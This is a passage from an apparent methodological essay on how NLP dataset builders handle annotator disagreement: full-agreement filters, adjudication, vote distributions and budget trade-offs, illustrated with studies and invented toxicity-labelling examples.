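Arai and Ren then picked 400 difficult items, partly by looking for disagreement between models and people. Selecting for difficulty is risky when the labels haven't been checked, because a model can be marked wrong for a correct answer. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 37% to 58% of the labels are wrong in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that an earlier model had misclassified. Arai and Ren sensibly guarded against this problem by requiring annotators to agree on an item before it could be selected as difficult.

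On the 400 items, people averaged 88%, while OpenAI's o3, the best model in the paper's main results, scored 67%. The paper's introduction instead gives the best score as 76%, for GPT-4o. Part of the human lead may come from the filter. If the human average covers the same workers whose votes selected the items, the four-in-five rule already guarantees them about 80%.

Doubtful items can also be repaired. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, built a test of implicature cancellation, in which a speaker takes back something they implied. For example, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks" suggests that the listener could buy them, and "Though they must have gotten around to it by now" withdraws the suggestion. Two linguists judged whether the implied meanings were plausible. Their raw agreement was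 0.85 and their kappa was 0.34. The researchers attribute the low kappa to one answer being much more common, as in the dogs' eyes example. A variant of kappa that fixes chance agreement at one half gives 0.70.

The linguists shared only the first of six batches, and one of them judged the other five alone. That round produced 18 replacement implicatures and 27 replacement cancellations, and seven items were dropped because the linguist could not fix them. The final 271 items are 97% of the original 278, far better coverage than Chen and Wang's 77%, but most of them rest on one expert's judgement. Chen and Wang could not have rewritten their items this way, since a rewritten comment would no longer be authentic.

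In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) offer some evidence from a different task against the common worry that filters leave only items too obvious to test anything. They produced pairs of customer-service conversations by instructing an AI agent to behave better in one than in the other, for example by being friendlier, and labelled which conversation should be better. Two small language models then compared the conversations, and either could reject the pair if it disagreed with the label.

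To check the filter, three people judged each of 150 unfiltered pairs. The labels matched the majority's choice on 73.3% of all pairs and on 84.6% of the 104 that passed the filter. Of the 36 pairs that the first model rejected, only 14 had a label that people agreed with, so it mostly removed bad labels. People's average confidence was only 0.02 higher for the surviving pairs, on a scale from 0 to 2. The final set of 1,000 pairs wasn't easy for models either, and the 25 tested scored between 36.8% and 85.1%.

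So a filter can improve labels without making a task trivial. It is less certain that requiring two linguists to agree has the same effect on implicit toxicity, because the filter in *PADMÉ* mostly caught conversations that did not match their instructions, and online comments have no instructions to check them against.

### Mistakes that annotators share

About 15% of the pairs that passed *PADMÉ*'s filter still had a label that most people rejected. This points to the main objection to requiring full agreement, which is that annotators can agree on a wrong label. Two annotators with the same training, background or blind spots can make the same mistake, and the filter will keep it.

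In the comment with the beef pun, for example, an annotator who took the odd character for a typing error might see only an irritated reply and label the comment non-toxic. Requiring full agreement removes the comment if only one of the two annotators makes this mistake, but keeps it with the wrong label if both do.

Suppose two annotators label 1,000 comments as toxic or non-toxic, and that each gets 100 wrong. What the filter achieves depends on whether they get the same ones wrong:

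| | Independent mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 880 |
| One wrong (removed) | 180 | 40 |
| Both wrong (kept) | 10 | 80 |
| Raw agreement | 82% | 96% |
| Wrong labels among those kept | 1.2% | 8.3% |

The annotators are equally accurate in both columns, but the pair with higher agreement produces a filtered dataset with about seven times the rate of wrong labels.

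Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this effect in language models. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority among 100 people. On the 319 items where all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Had their mistakes been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' errors, φ, into a number of independent votes:

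effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 models and φ = 0.39, nine votes are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. In the invented example, φ is 0.78 for the annotators who share most of their mistakes, so their two votes are equivalent to about 1.1, and the second annotator adds almost nothing.

People's labels seem to be less alike than models' labels. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, but this is a rough figure for random members of a large crowd. Chen and Wang's two experts shared a specialism and had trained together, so their mistakes may well overlap more than those of a crowd. Kohli's sample also included many items that divide people, where calling the majority "right" is debatable.

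A defender of the filter can reply that other ways of settling labels also miss mistakes that every annotator makes. Majority vote keeps these mistakes, and an adjudicator who looks only at disputes never sees them. Full agreement at least removes the mistakes that only one annotator makes. On this view, the problem is the choice of annotators, and the solution is to recruit people with different backgrounds and have an outsider check a sample of the agreed items.

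The reply is right, but annotators who differ more in what they know and notice will also disagree more often. Their agreement will be better evidence, but a dataset builder who recruits them and still requires unanimity will have to discard more comments.

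## The case for resolving disagreements instead of discarding the items

Some annotators disagree only because one of them has misunderstood the comment. If one annotator mistakes the beef pun for a typing error, the other can explain it in seconds, and the comment can stay in the dataset. Harder cases are useful too. A social media platform must either remove a comment or leave it up, even when its moderators disagree, so a dataset meant to help with that decision should include the comments that make it difficult.

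The benefit of resolving disagreements depends on how accurate the resolved labels are. In the earlier example of independent mistakes, the filter removes 180 of 1,000 comments and leaves 820, of which 10 (1.2%) have a wrong label. If a third annotator instead settles the 180 disputed comments and is right 90% of the time, 18 of those labels are wrong. The dataset then keeps all 1,000 comments, with 28 wrong labels (2.8%). If the disputed comments are so hard that the third annotator is right only half the time, 90 of those labels are wrong and the dataset's error rate is 10%.

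### Four ways to settle a dispute

The cheapest way to resolve a disagreement is to ask a third annotator, whose label decides. Chen and Wang would have needed 903 judgements on top of the 8,000 their two experts had made. A third vote always produces a majority when there are only two possible labels, but with more labels all three annotators may differ. In one stage of *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test for AI tutors, three workers labelled each of 3,600 items, and a senior researcher had to settle the 152 (4.2%) that received three different labels. If the researchers publish the votes, users of the dataset can see that an annotator disagreed but not why.

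An expert adjudicator costs more per item but can weigh reasons as well as votes. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) compares an AI system's answers about cancer patients with those of experts. A senior haematologist saw both annotators' answers side by side, with their comments and selected evidence, then gave a final answer or abstained. The researchers excluded the questions that ended in abstention. They also recorded the kind of disagreement, which is far more useful than a two-to-one vote. Sometimes the annotators had reached different clinical conclusions, and sometimes both were right but had answered in different levels of detail.

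Annotators can also talk until they agree. For *Abusive Language Detection in Heterogeneous Contexts* (2021), a team of 17 psychology students met weekly to discuss disputed comments, looking up expressions in sources such as Urban Dictionary and drawing on the group's varied cultural backgrounds. Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing CAD*, also used group adjudication for a dataset of abuse on Reddit. According to *Graphically Speaking* (2025), the dataset has about 25,000 comments, and two trained annotators labelled each one before settling their disagreements under an expert's supervision. Discussion suits implied meaning, since an annotator may have missed an insult only because they didn't know a slang term. But it takes up several people's time at once, and unless someone takes notes, the final label is the only record of it.

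The fourth procedure is to rewrite the guidelines until annotators agree. Four mental health professionals did this for *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a dataset for detecting mental health crises. In the first three of ten rounds, two of them labelled each item independently, and the team used their disagreements to clarify the rules. After the first round they added a label for child abuse, and in the third they began to separate passive from active suicidal thoughts. Once agreement was satisfactory, they assigned one annotator to each item, and a senior psychologist reviewed ambiguous cases.

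Resolving disagreements in a pilot saves work later, but Klie and colleagues warn that late rule changes may force researchers to label earlier items again. They recommend putting as many difficult cases as possible into the pilot. Anyone can read the rules that came out of the early disagreements, but later disagreements go unnoticed because only one annotator labels each item after the pilot.

### What researchers report doing

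Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. Adding up their counts for the whole period gives these shares:

| How the researchers settled disagreements | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No method described | 2,030 | 76.1% |
| Majority vote | 336 | 12.6% |
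| Consensus discussion | 128 | 4.8% |
| Other or mixed | 63 | 2.4% |
| Expert adjudication | 56 | 2.1% |
| Third annotator | 35 | 1.3% |
| Label distribution | 14 | 0.5% |
| Weighted voting | 5 | 0.2% |

Some tasks in the first row needed no method, for example because only one person labelled each item. Of the 637 tasks with a described method, 53% used majority vote and 34% used one of the three procedures that involve a further person or a discussion. The smaller figures are rough, since the model's answers to this question matched human readers' answers about 80% of the time.

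The survey can't show how common the full-agreement filter is, because it has no category for discarding disputed items. It records whether researchers filtered their annotations afterwards, but that covers everything from removing careless workers to dropping faulty items.

### Applying a standard or giving an opinion

Whether a disagreement can be resolved depends on what the annotators were asked to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply one stated standard whatever they think of it, from descriptive annotation, in which they report their own judgement. A company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive annotation, while a researcher studying how people differ over hate speech needs descriptive annotation.

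Adjudication fits only prescriptive annotation, where a disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were unclear, both of which can be fixed. A descriptive task asks annotators for their own opinions, so two people who honestly disagree have both done what was asked. An adjudicator has nothing to correct, and a single label would hide the differences that the task was meant to collect.

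Röttger and colleagues showed how much the instructions matter by giving the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 people, who labelled each tweet hateful or not:

| Instructions | Average raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally find the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

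The short definition did not help, apparently because people relied on their own views instead. Detailed guidelines don't always work either. Haber and colleagues (2023) trained annotators to apply extensive guidelines to 15,000 comments for a study of online attacks. Kunilovskaya and colleagues reprint parts of the study as a model of thorough reporting, but all three annotators agreed on whether a comment was an attack in only 49.4% of cases, and kappa was 0.31.

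Chen and Wang's dataset falls between descriptive datasets, which record annotators' own opinions, and prescriptive ones, which apply a single standard. They trained their experts together, as for a prescriptive task, but also held that toxicity has no right or wrong answer. If the labels record opinions, the 903 disagreements are themselves useful data, but if the labels apply a standard, someone could have settled most of them. Röttger and colleagues call this sort of dataset an "undesirable middle ground" because it neither shows the range of opinion nor consistently applies one view.

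A rule can also lead annotators to agree on a label without showing them what the speaker meant. If the rule were that a joke is toxic only when it makes no sense without a stereotype, annotators would probably agree to label the stranger's comment about warning the pedestrians "non-toxic", since people make the same joke about any new driver.

### Three hundred lines of rules

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) takes the prescriptive approach much further. It defines each category of harm in a "constitution", a document with required elements, steps for deciding, exclusions and worked examples. The harassment constitution is more than 300 lines long. Content counts as harassment only if it has a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour, such as threats or a sustained campaign.

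Four people applied the full constitutions to 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests to chatbots. Berlin and Swanda then compared three of these people with three language models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the same documents. The table shows how often each trio failed to agree unanimously on whether the user was trying to cause or obtain harm:

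| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |

The gap for harassment is about two conversations. The gap for non-violent crime is large, and much of it may come from one misunderstanding. When a user asked how to download a copyrighted film for free, only one of the four people labelled it a crime, although the constitution lists piracy. Berlin and Swanda count 100 similar cases, and the human trio disagreed on only about 118 conversations in this category.

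Berlin and Swanda also examined the 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models, and found two recurring human errors. Annotators treated the categories as mutually exclusive, so when they labelled a conversation "financial harm", they did not also label it non-violent crime. They also reacted to alarming content without working through the rules, for example by flagging a death threat with no identifiable target. Berlin and Swanda think that nobody can hold such long rules in mind while labelling, though they concede that better training would probably reduce the second error.

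The models' higher agreement does not make them right, and Kohli's finding that nine models' votes were worth about two independent ones is a reason for caution. The people were also right to disagree with an early version of the harassment rules. That version excluded political criticism of public figures, and it missed 26 conversations that should have counted as harassment, including 17 requests to invent defamatory stories about named politicians. Annotators who followed it perfectly would have agreed with one another and mislabelled all 26. All four people had labelled 23 of them as harassment, and later versions of the rules caught more such cases.

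Even with the revised rules, the three models disagreed 191 times on a separate set of ordinary chatbot conversations. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample and found that most of these cases were truly ambiguous. Each model cited a different passage of the same document, and a person could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. HarmBench requests also tend to be explicit about what the user wants. Comments whose meaning readers must infer would probably leave more such cases, because annotators must interpret a comment before applying a rule to it, and their interpretations may differ.

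### Settling what a speaker felt

Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026), in *CEI*, adjudicated disagreements about implied meaning. Their benchmark has 300 short invented scenes in which someone speaks indirectly, through sarcasm, mixed signals, strategic politeness, passive aggression or deflection. Three trained students read each scene and chose which of eight emotions the speaker most likely felt.

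Kappa was 0.21 overall, ranging from 0.06 for deflection to 0.25 for sarcasm. All three students agreed on 43 scenes, two of three agreed on 163, and all three differed on 94. Requiring full agreement would have left 14% of the benchmark. Chun and colleagues kept all 300 scenes, using the majority label where there was one and having an adjudicator settle the three-way splits.

In one of those splits, someone tells a sibling who keeps skipping their turn to cook that it's fine and offers to make dinner again. One student chose sadness, another surprise and the third joy. The adjudicator chose sadness because of the resentment building in the scene. Anger seems at least as good an answer, but none of the students had picked it.

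The adjudicator considered whether the students agreed that the emotion was positive or negative, and whether one of them had misread the scene. Checking for misreadings can expose a mistake. But students often agreed that an emotion was negative, and that agreement doesn't show whether the right label is sadness or fear. The guidelines described disagreement as "expected and informative" and gave an example in which trust, fear and surprise were all defensible. That makes the task largely descriptive, so the adjudicator had no standard to apply for many scenes.

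The adjudication took eight hours. Chun and colleagues say the adjudicator reviewed 47 flagged scenes, but they also say they flagged every three-way split, and there were 94. Each scene therefore took about ten minutes or about five, depending on which count is right. At those rates, one person could settle Chen and Wang's 903 disputes in 77 to 154 hours, or roughly two to four working weeks, so the time required is by itself a weak reason for discarding them.

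### Objections to a settled label

Critics of adjudication object that it treats one person's reading as the truth. In CEI, a single adjudicator decided the items on which the students split three ways, which make up almost a third of the answer key. A second adjudicator could independently settle a sample of the same disputes, and the researchers could report how often the two agree. For prescriptive tasks, adjudicators could also record which guideline they applied to each item, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes for annotators. Readers could then check a decision against the rule instead of trusting the adjudicator.

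In a discussion, the most confident or senior person may win regardless of who is right. Annotators can guard against this by writing down their labels and reasons before they meet. The team can then count how often each person's first label prevailed. If one annotator's nearly always did, that person could have produced nearly the same labels alone.

Every procedure for resolving disagreements is open to the objection that a settled label looks as certain as an undisputed one. CEI's final label is "sadness" both for the disputed scene about dinner and for a scene that all three students labelled "sadness". The remedy is to publish the original votes beside the final label, as Chun and colleagues did. A simple flag also helps. When two stages of labelling conflicted on 57 questions in *SafeTutors*, the researchers removed 21 faulty ones and kept the other 36, marked as ambiguous.

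Publishing the votes costs almost nothing, and anyone who wants only agreed items can then apply the full-agreement filter in a minute.

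## The case for keeping disagreement as part of the data

Some researchers would replace the final label with the distribution of annotators' votes, rather than just publish the votes beside it. On this view, if three of five readers find a comment toxic, the right answer is that about 60% of readers do, and a good model should predict that figure.

### What a single label leaves out

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) used sentences about medicine to argue for keeping disagreement. They asked people which relation a sentence expressed between two terms, such as "treats" or "causes". When a sentence described antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus, everyone chose "treats". Annotators disagreed about another sentence, which said that when antibiotics were scarce during the Second World War, people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. A reader can infer from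 this that antibiotics treat typhus, but a more literal reader finds no clear relation. Aroyo and Welty conclude that disagreement is "not noise but signal", because it shows how clearly a sentence expresses a relation. Labelling both sentences "treats" would hide that difference in clarity.

In Aroyo and Welty's work, medical experts were far more likely than other people to mark a relation that a sentence did not express, because they knew it to be true. Two specialists in pragmatics could similarly find an insult that few ordinary Weibo users would see. Aroyo and Welty also object to detailed guidelines, which they say raise agreement by forcing annotators into choices they don't believe in. This objection seems too sweeping, since a clear rule prevents some misunderstandings. The case for keeping the votes doesn't depend on their claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative".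 Someone who thinks that every comment has one correct reading may still want to know how many people will take offence at it.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers the term "variation" because "disagreement" implies that two views cannot both hold. Annotators may differ because a text is ambiguous, because they are unsure, or because several answers are reasonable. Plank counts slips of attention as errors, not variation. She argues that keeping only one label per item loses information and affects every later step, because researchers then train models to give one answer and score them against one answer.

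Plank objects to filtering because it wastes data and can make models worse. She cites Jamison and Gurevych for the second point, although moderate filtering usually helped their models.

Another argument for keeping disagreement is fairness. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that people whose experience helps them recognise an insult will lose a majority vote if few of them are annotators. Older adults, for instance, can see remarks about ageing differently from the mostly younger people who do online annotation work. If a lone older annotator objects to a joke about age, a majority vote overrules the objection, whereas a full-agreement filter removes both the joke and the objection from the dataset.

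In 2021, Basile and colleagues called on researchers to take disagreement into account in evaluation and to publish every annotator's labels. Plank repeats the call, even if researchers can do this for only a small part of a dataset. Such views are now common in print. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research on annotation from seven venues, describe disagreement as a "vital sociotechnical signal". Kunilovskaya and colleagues' survey showed that practice is well behind these views.

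### Eight annotators who did not have to agree

*ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) presents a dataset of messages that people sent to three chatbots. Eight gender studies students judged whether each message was abusive, how severe the abuse was, whom it targeted and whether it was explicit or implicit. The researchers revised the guidelines over three rounds of 100 examples and invited the students to discuss cases of low agreement, but did not make them settle on an answer. At least three students then labelled each of 6,837 messages, which gave 20,710 ratings.

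Krippendorff's alpha among the student annotators was 0.69 for whether a message was abusive, 0.46 for severity and only 0.26 for whether abuse was explicit or implicit. The students could disagree even about whether an implicit case was abuse, because they had to infer the user's tone from details such as the capitals in "I KNOW!!!!". On the explicit–implicit question, each student agreed more with their own earlier labels than with the other students. This suggests that they had different but fairly stable ideas of what counts as implicit.

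The students also disagreed about sexism. Some regarded all sexual harassment as sexist, yet only about 22% of the harassment examples were also labeled "sexist". An adjudicator could have settled this with a rule, but only by taking a side in a real dispute about what sexism is.

Of the messages, 27% received an "abusive" rating from at least one student, while 20% of all ratings were "abusive". Cercas Curry and colleagues released the individual ratings for two of the three chatbots and withheld the third set for privacy reasons.

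### Scoring a model against five votes

Suppose five annotators read the stranger's comment about warning the pedestrians, and three call it toxic. The label distribution is 0.6 toxic and 0.4 non-toxic. Model A assigns the comment a 0.45 probability of being toxic, and Model B assigns it 0.95.

Cross-entropy is one way to compare these predictions with the votes. For each label, it multiplies the share of annotators who chose it, p, by the logarithm of the model's probability for it, q:

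cross-entropy = −Σ p × ln(q)

The cross-entropy for Model A is −(0.6 × ln 0.45 + 0.4 × ln 0.55) = 0.72. The Manhattan distance is simpler and adds up the absolute differences between the two distributions, which for Model A gives |0.6 − 0.45| + |0.4 − 0.55| = 0.30.

| | Model A | Model B | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "toxic" | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Matches the majority label | no | yes | yes |
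| Cross-entropy (lower is better) | 0.72 | 1.23 | 0.67 |
| Manhattan distance (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

Only Model B is right by accuracy. Model A scores better on the other two measures because it comes close to the real split, while Model B is nearly certain about a comment that two in five readers see differently. Model B is still the better choice here for someone who only wants the majority's answer.

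A perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.67 on this comment but 0 on a unanimous one, so a dataset's average depends partly on how much its annotators disagree. Cross-entropy also penalizes overconfidence very heavily. If Model B raised its probability to 0.999, its cross-entropy would more than double to 2.76, while its Manhattan distance would rise only from 0.70 to 0.80.

Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025) abandoned cross-entropy for such reasons when they organised the third Learning with Disagreements shared task, a competition in which teams build systems for the same data. They instead used the Manhattan distance for unordered labels and the Wasserstein distance for rating scales. The Wasserstein distance reflects how far apart the ratings are, so if all annotators rate a reply 6 out of 6 for sarcasm, a prediction of 5 is penalised less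 than a prediction of 1.

### Predicting individual annotators

A model can also predict each annotator's label, and researchers can then combine the predictions into a distribution. Davani and colleagues used a network with one shared representation of the text and a separate output for each annotator. This becomes impractical with many annotators. One well-known hate speech dataset had more than 8,000, and in an emotion dataset with over 82, some people labelled as few as three texts.

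Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, therefore group annotators who tend to agree:

1. For every two annotators who labelled some of the same texts, calculate their agreement, usually as kappa.
2. Treat low agreement as distance, and use a standard clustering method to put annotators who are close together in the same group.
3. Give each text one label per group, by majority vote within the group.
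4. Train a model to predict the groups' labels.

Belay and colleagues sort annotators into groups without needing information about their age, gender or nationality. For example, they sorted eleven annotators of Nigerian Pidgin posts into groups of three, three and five. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, they report better results with this method than with majority labels or with modelling every annotator separately.

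However, they scored the models against majority labels. Their results show that knowing how groups of annotators differ helps to predict the majority, but not how well the models represent a minority. Plank had complained in 2022 that most new methods for learning from variation were still tested against single labels. The majority vote inside each group also removes some dissent. The method would not help with Chen and Wang's data, because two experts labelled everything and each would form a group of one.

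The 2025 shared task tested predictions of individual labels on four datasets. For irony and inference (whether one sentence follows from another), the table shows the share of labels that systems got wrong. For sarcasm and paraphrase, which used rating scales, it shows the average error as a share of the scale's length.

| Task | Annotators | Best system | Always the most common label | Random answers |
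|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in online replies | 506 | 28.9% | 31.6% | 49.9% |
| Sarcasm in replies | 872 | 15.6% | 23.9% | 35.2% |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 4 | 8.0% | 36.2% | 36.7% |
| Inference | 4 | 12.4% | 34.5% | 49.7% |

The irony data most resemble implicit toxicity, since annotators read a post and judged what a reply to it meant. On these data, only the winning team beat the simple baseline by a significant margin. It also predicted the distribution of votes best, but its Manhattan distance of 0.42 means that its estimate of the share of annotators who saw irony was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline.

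Systems did much better on the two tasks where the same four people labelled every item and explained their labels. The leading systems used those explanations, which most datasets lack. The winning team found that examples of an annotator's earlier labels helped a lot but demographic details made almost no difference, although knowing nationality and ethnicity helped another team. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show whether a system could predict how a new reader would react.

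### Objections

If a dataset keeps every annotator's vote, a platform can choose after the labelling what share of toxic votes justifies removing a comment. A site for children might hide anything that 20% of annotators find toxic, while a political forum might set the cut-off at 70%. A majority label fixes the cut-off at half for both. Vote shares are less helpful to a platform that enforces a written policy, because whether a comment breaks a rule doesn't depend on how many people find it toxic.

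Having few votes per comment is a more serious problem. With two annotators, a comment can only score 0%, 50% or 100% toxic. If 30% of all readers would call a comment toxic, two randomly chosen readers will agree 58% of the time, and the comment will look uncontested. With five readers, the chance of unanimity falls to 17%. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) gives the small number of annotators as one reason datasets seldom capture disagreement.

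Researchers differ on how many judgements per item are enough. In Aroyo and Welty's experiments, the pattern of judgements stopped changing at about 15 people per sentence. Kohli, in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models for an inference task on one to 100 judgements per item. About ten were enough for a model to come close to the distributions of human judgements, but models needed 20 to 50 to learn which items divide people.

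Another difficulty is that one careless vote among five looks the same as a minority view. Aroyo and Welty set aside the least clear sentences, so that nobody is penalised for being given many of them, and then compare each annotator with the others. They treat annotators as careless if they regularly disagree with the group and don't generally agree with any other individual. They report that such measures are more than 90% effective. But the only older person in a group of young annotators might fit the same description, so the check is safest when several annotators share each viewpoint.

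The last objection is that collecting many judgements per pair is expensive. At 15 judgements per pair, Chen and Wang's 8,000 judgements would have covered only 533 pairs. Ordinary annotators are cheaper than experts, and in Aroyo and Welty's medical task they were about as accurate (81% against 79%). Their judgements may be better evidence when the comments were written for ordinary social media users. Using them reduces the expense, but a limited budget still has to be divided.

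### More comments or more judgements per comment

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, recommend one judgement per item. They repeatedly drew smaller studies from data in which professional translators had marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems. Where one study found a significant difference between systems, they checked how often a second study ranked those systems in the same order. For the same number of judgements, labelling every document once gave consistently more stable rankings than labelling half as many documents twice.

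A little algebra explains why. Suppose researchers can afford B judgements and spread them over N items, with K judgements each. Let I be the variance between items and J the variance between judgements of the same item. If the judgements are independent, the variance of a system's average score is

I / N + J / (N × K) = (K × I + J) / B

When the total number of judgements is fixed, the variance of the estimated average grows with the number of judgements per item, so one judgement per item is best. If the variance between items equals the variance between judgements of the same item, collecting a second judgement per item raises the variance of the average by half. Errors in individual judgements largely cancel out in the average, but extra judgements per item don't make up for the items left out.

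Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They simulated annotators and two models, using patterns from real data such as ratings of toxic comments. One model's answers followed the same distribution as the annotators', and the other's deviated slightly from it. For a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 judgements per item could make it easier to detect the better model. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 judgements per item to find a significant difference in average error.

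The two studies measured different things. Riley and colleagues wanted an average over many items, while Homan and colleagues compared the models with annotators item by item, which requires a good estimate for each item. Suppose 30% of readers would call each of many comments toxic. One model correctly predicts 30% for every comment, and another predicts 0%. Their expected Manhattan distances from the collected votes are:

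| Judgements per comment | Model that predicts 30% | Model that predicts 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 15 | 0.19 | 0.60 |

If each comment has only one judgement, every recorded share is either 0% or 100%, so the correct model gets the worse score. Labelling more comments would only make this wrong result look more certain.

The choice of measure also mattered in Homan and colleagues' simulations. When they counted the items on which each model came closer to the annotators, adding items helped more than adding judgements per item, because small errors in an item's score seldom change which model is closer.

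Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, compared measures directly, again by simulation. The table shows the smallest budget they tried that reliably separated a good model from one with 30% noise mixed into its answers, and the best way to spend it:

| Data | Accuracy against the most common label | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 judgements, 1 per item | 1,000 judgements, 120 per item |
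| Chatbot safety | 1,000 judgements, 1 per item | 500 judgements, 80 per item |
| Offensive texts, annotators from 21 countries | 2,500 judgements, 2 per item | 1,000 judgements, 140 per item |

So keeping the distribution need not require more judgements in total. But 1,000 judgements at 120 per comment cover only about eight comments. That may be enough in a simulation that adds the same kind of noise to every item. A real model, however, may fail on puns and do well on sarcasm, and eight comments are too few to reveal that. The simulated models also gave as many answers per item as the annotators did, so some of the benefit may come from sampling the models more often, which takes little compute.

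These simulations treated every judgement as independent, although one harsh annotator may affect hundreds of items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected this by resampling real annotators. In the toxic comment data, the same people had labelled whole batches of 20 comments. Accounting for this raised the budget needed from 500 judgements to 2,500 for accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 for a measure based on the distribution. For the distribution-based measure, the best number of judgements per comment also rose from 9 to 20. At that rate, 1,000 judgements would cover 50 comments, which is a more believable test than eight comments but still a small one.

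Researchers can combine the two designs. Chen and Wang compared prompts by accuracy, so many more judgements on every pair would have helped them little. To learn how readers divide, they could have collected 13 more judgements on each of 200 of their 4,000 pairs, or 2,600 in total. The 200 would need to be a random sample that included pairs the experts had agreed on, because two experts can easily agree on a comment that would divide a larger group.

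## What full agreement removes from a dataset

Whether two experts agree on a comment depends partly on which two experts the researchers happened to hire. Suppose that a share p of all suitable experts would read a comment as toxic. If k of them label it independently, there are three possible outcomes:

- All k call it toxic, with probability p^k, and it stays in the dataset as toxic.
- All k call it non-toxic, with probability (1 − p)^k, and it stays as non-toxic.
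- They disagree, and the filter removes it.

Under a full-agreement requirement, a comment that 97% of experts find toxic has a 94% chance of staying in the dataset if two annotators label it. A comment that divides experts evenly has a 50% chance with two annotators and a 6% chance with five. The requirement therefore removes the most comments from whichever class has the most comments that divide experts.

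### A thousand invented comments

Imagine 700 harmless comments, 100 explicitly toxic ones and 200 implicitly toxic ones. A randomly chosen expert calls a harmless comment toxic 3% of the time, an explicitly toxic one 97% of the time and an implicitly toxic one 60% of the time. On average, the filter leaves the following:

| | Before filtering | 2 annotators | 3 annotators | 5 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
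| Comments kept | 1,000 | 857 | 786 | 705 |
| Toxic share | 30% | 19% | 17% | 14% |
| Implicit share of the toxic comments | 67% | 43% | 32% | 15% |
| Implicitly toxic comments removed | – | 96 | 144 | 182 |
| Implicitly toxic comments kept as "non-toxic" | – | 32 | 13 | 2 |

With two annotators, 94 of the 100 explicitly toxic comments stay in the dataset as toxic, but only 72 of the 200 implicitly toxic ones do. Someone who collected these comments to study implicit toxicity would end up with a toxic class that is mostly explicit.

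The last row shows that full agreement can also let wrong labels through. Each expert misses the insult in an implicitly toxic comment 40% of the time, so both miss it 16% of the time, and 32 such comments enter the dataset as non-toxic. Nothing flags them as doubtful, and a model that correctly labels one toxic will be marked wrong. Adding annotators nearly eliminates these errors, but with five annotators the filter also removes 182 of the 200 implicitly toxic comments.

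This loss would be hard to anticipate from agreement statistics. Two annotators would agree on 86% of the 1,000 comments, with a kappa of 0.61, slightly above the 0.56 estimated for Chen and Wang's comments.

With three annotators, roughly half of the fall from 30% to 17% comes from annotators missing insults, and the rest from removing disputed comments. If a majority vote settled every label instead, all 1,000 comments would stay, but only 23% would be labeled toxic, because the majority would label about 70 of the implicitly toxic comments non-toxic.

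Requiring full agreement can also raise the toxic share. Harmless comments on heated topics may look suspicious, so annotators may disagree about them. If experts called harmless comments toxic 20% of the time and recognised toxic ones 90% of the time, keeping only the comments on which two annotators agreed would raise the toxic share from 30% to about 38%.

### Readers who think alike

The table assumes that researchers draw experts at random from one pool, that the experts label without conferring, and that every comment in a group has the same p. The independence assumption matters most. Dawid and Skene's classic statistical model of annotators (1979) also multiplies the annotators' probabilities together. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that this product can be wrong if annotators' labels depend on one another even among items with the same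 true label.

Dependence is likely with implied meaning, since experts with similar backgrounds tend to miss the same insults. Implicitly toxic comments also differ from one another: 90% of experts might catch a worn-out stereotype, and only 30% an obscure pun. Both make annotators' labels rise and fall together. If c is the correlation between two annotators' labels, the chance that they agree changes to

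P(both say toxic) = p² + c × p(1 − p)

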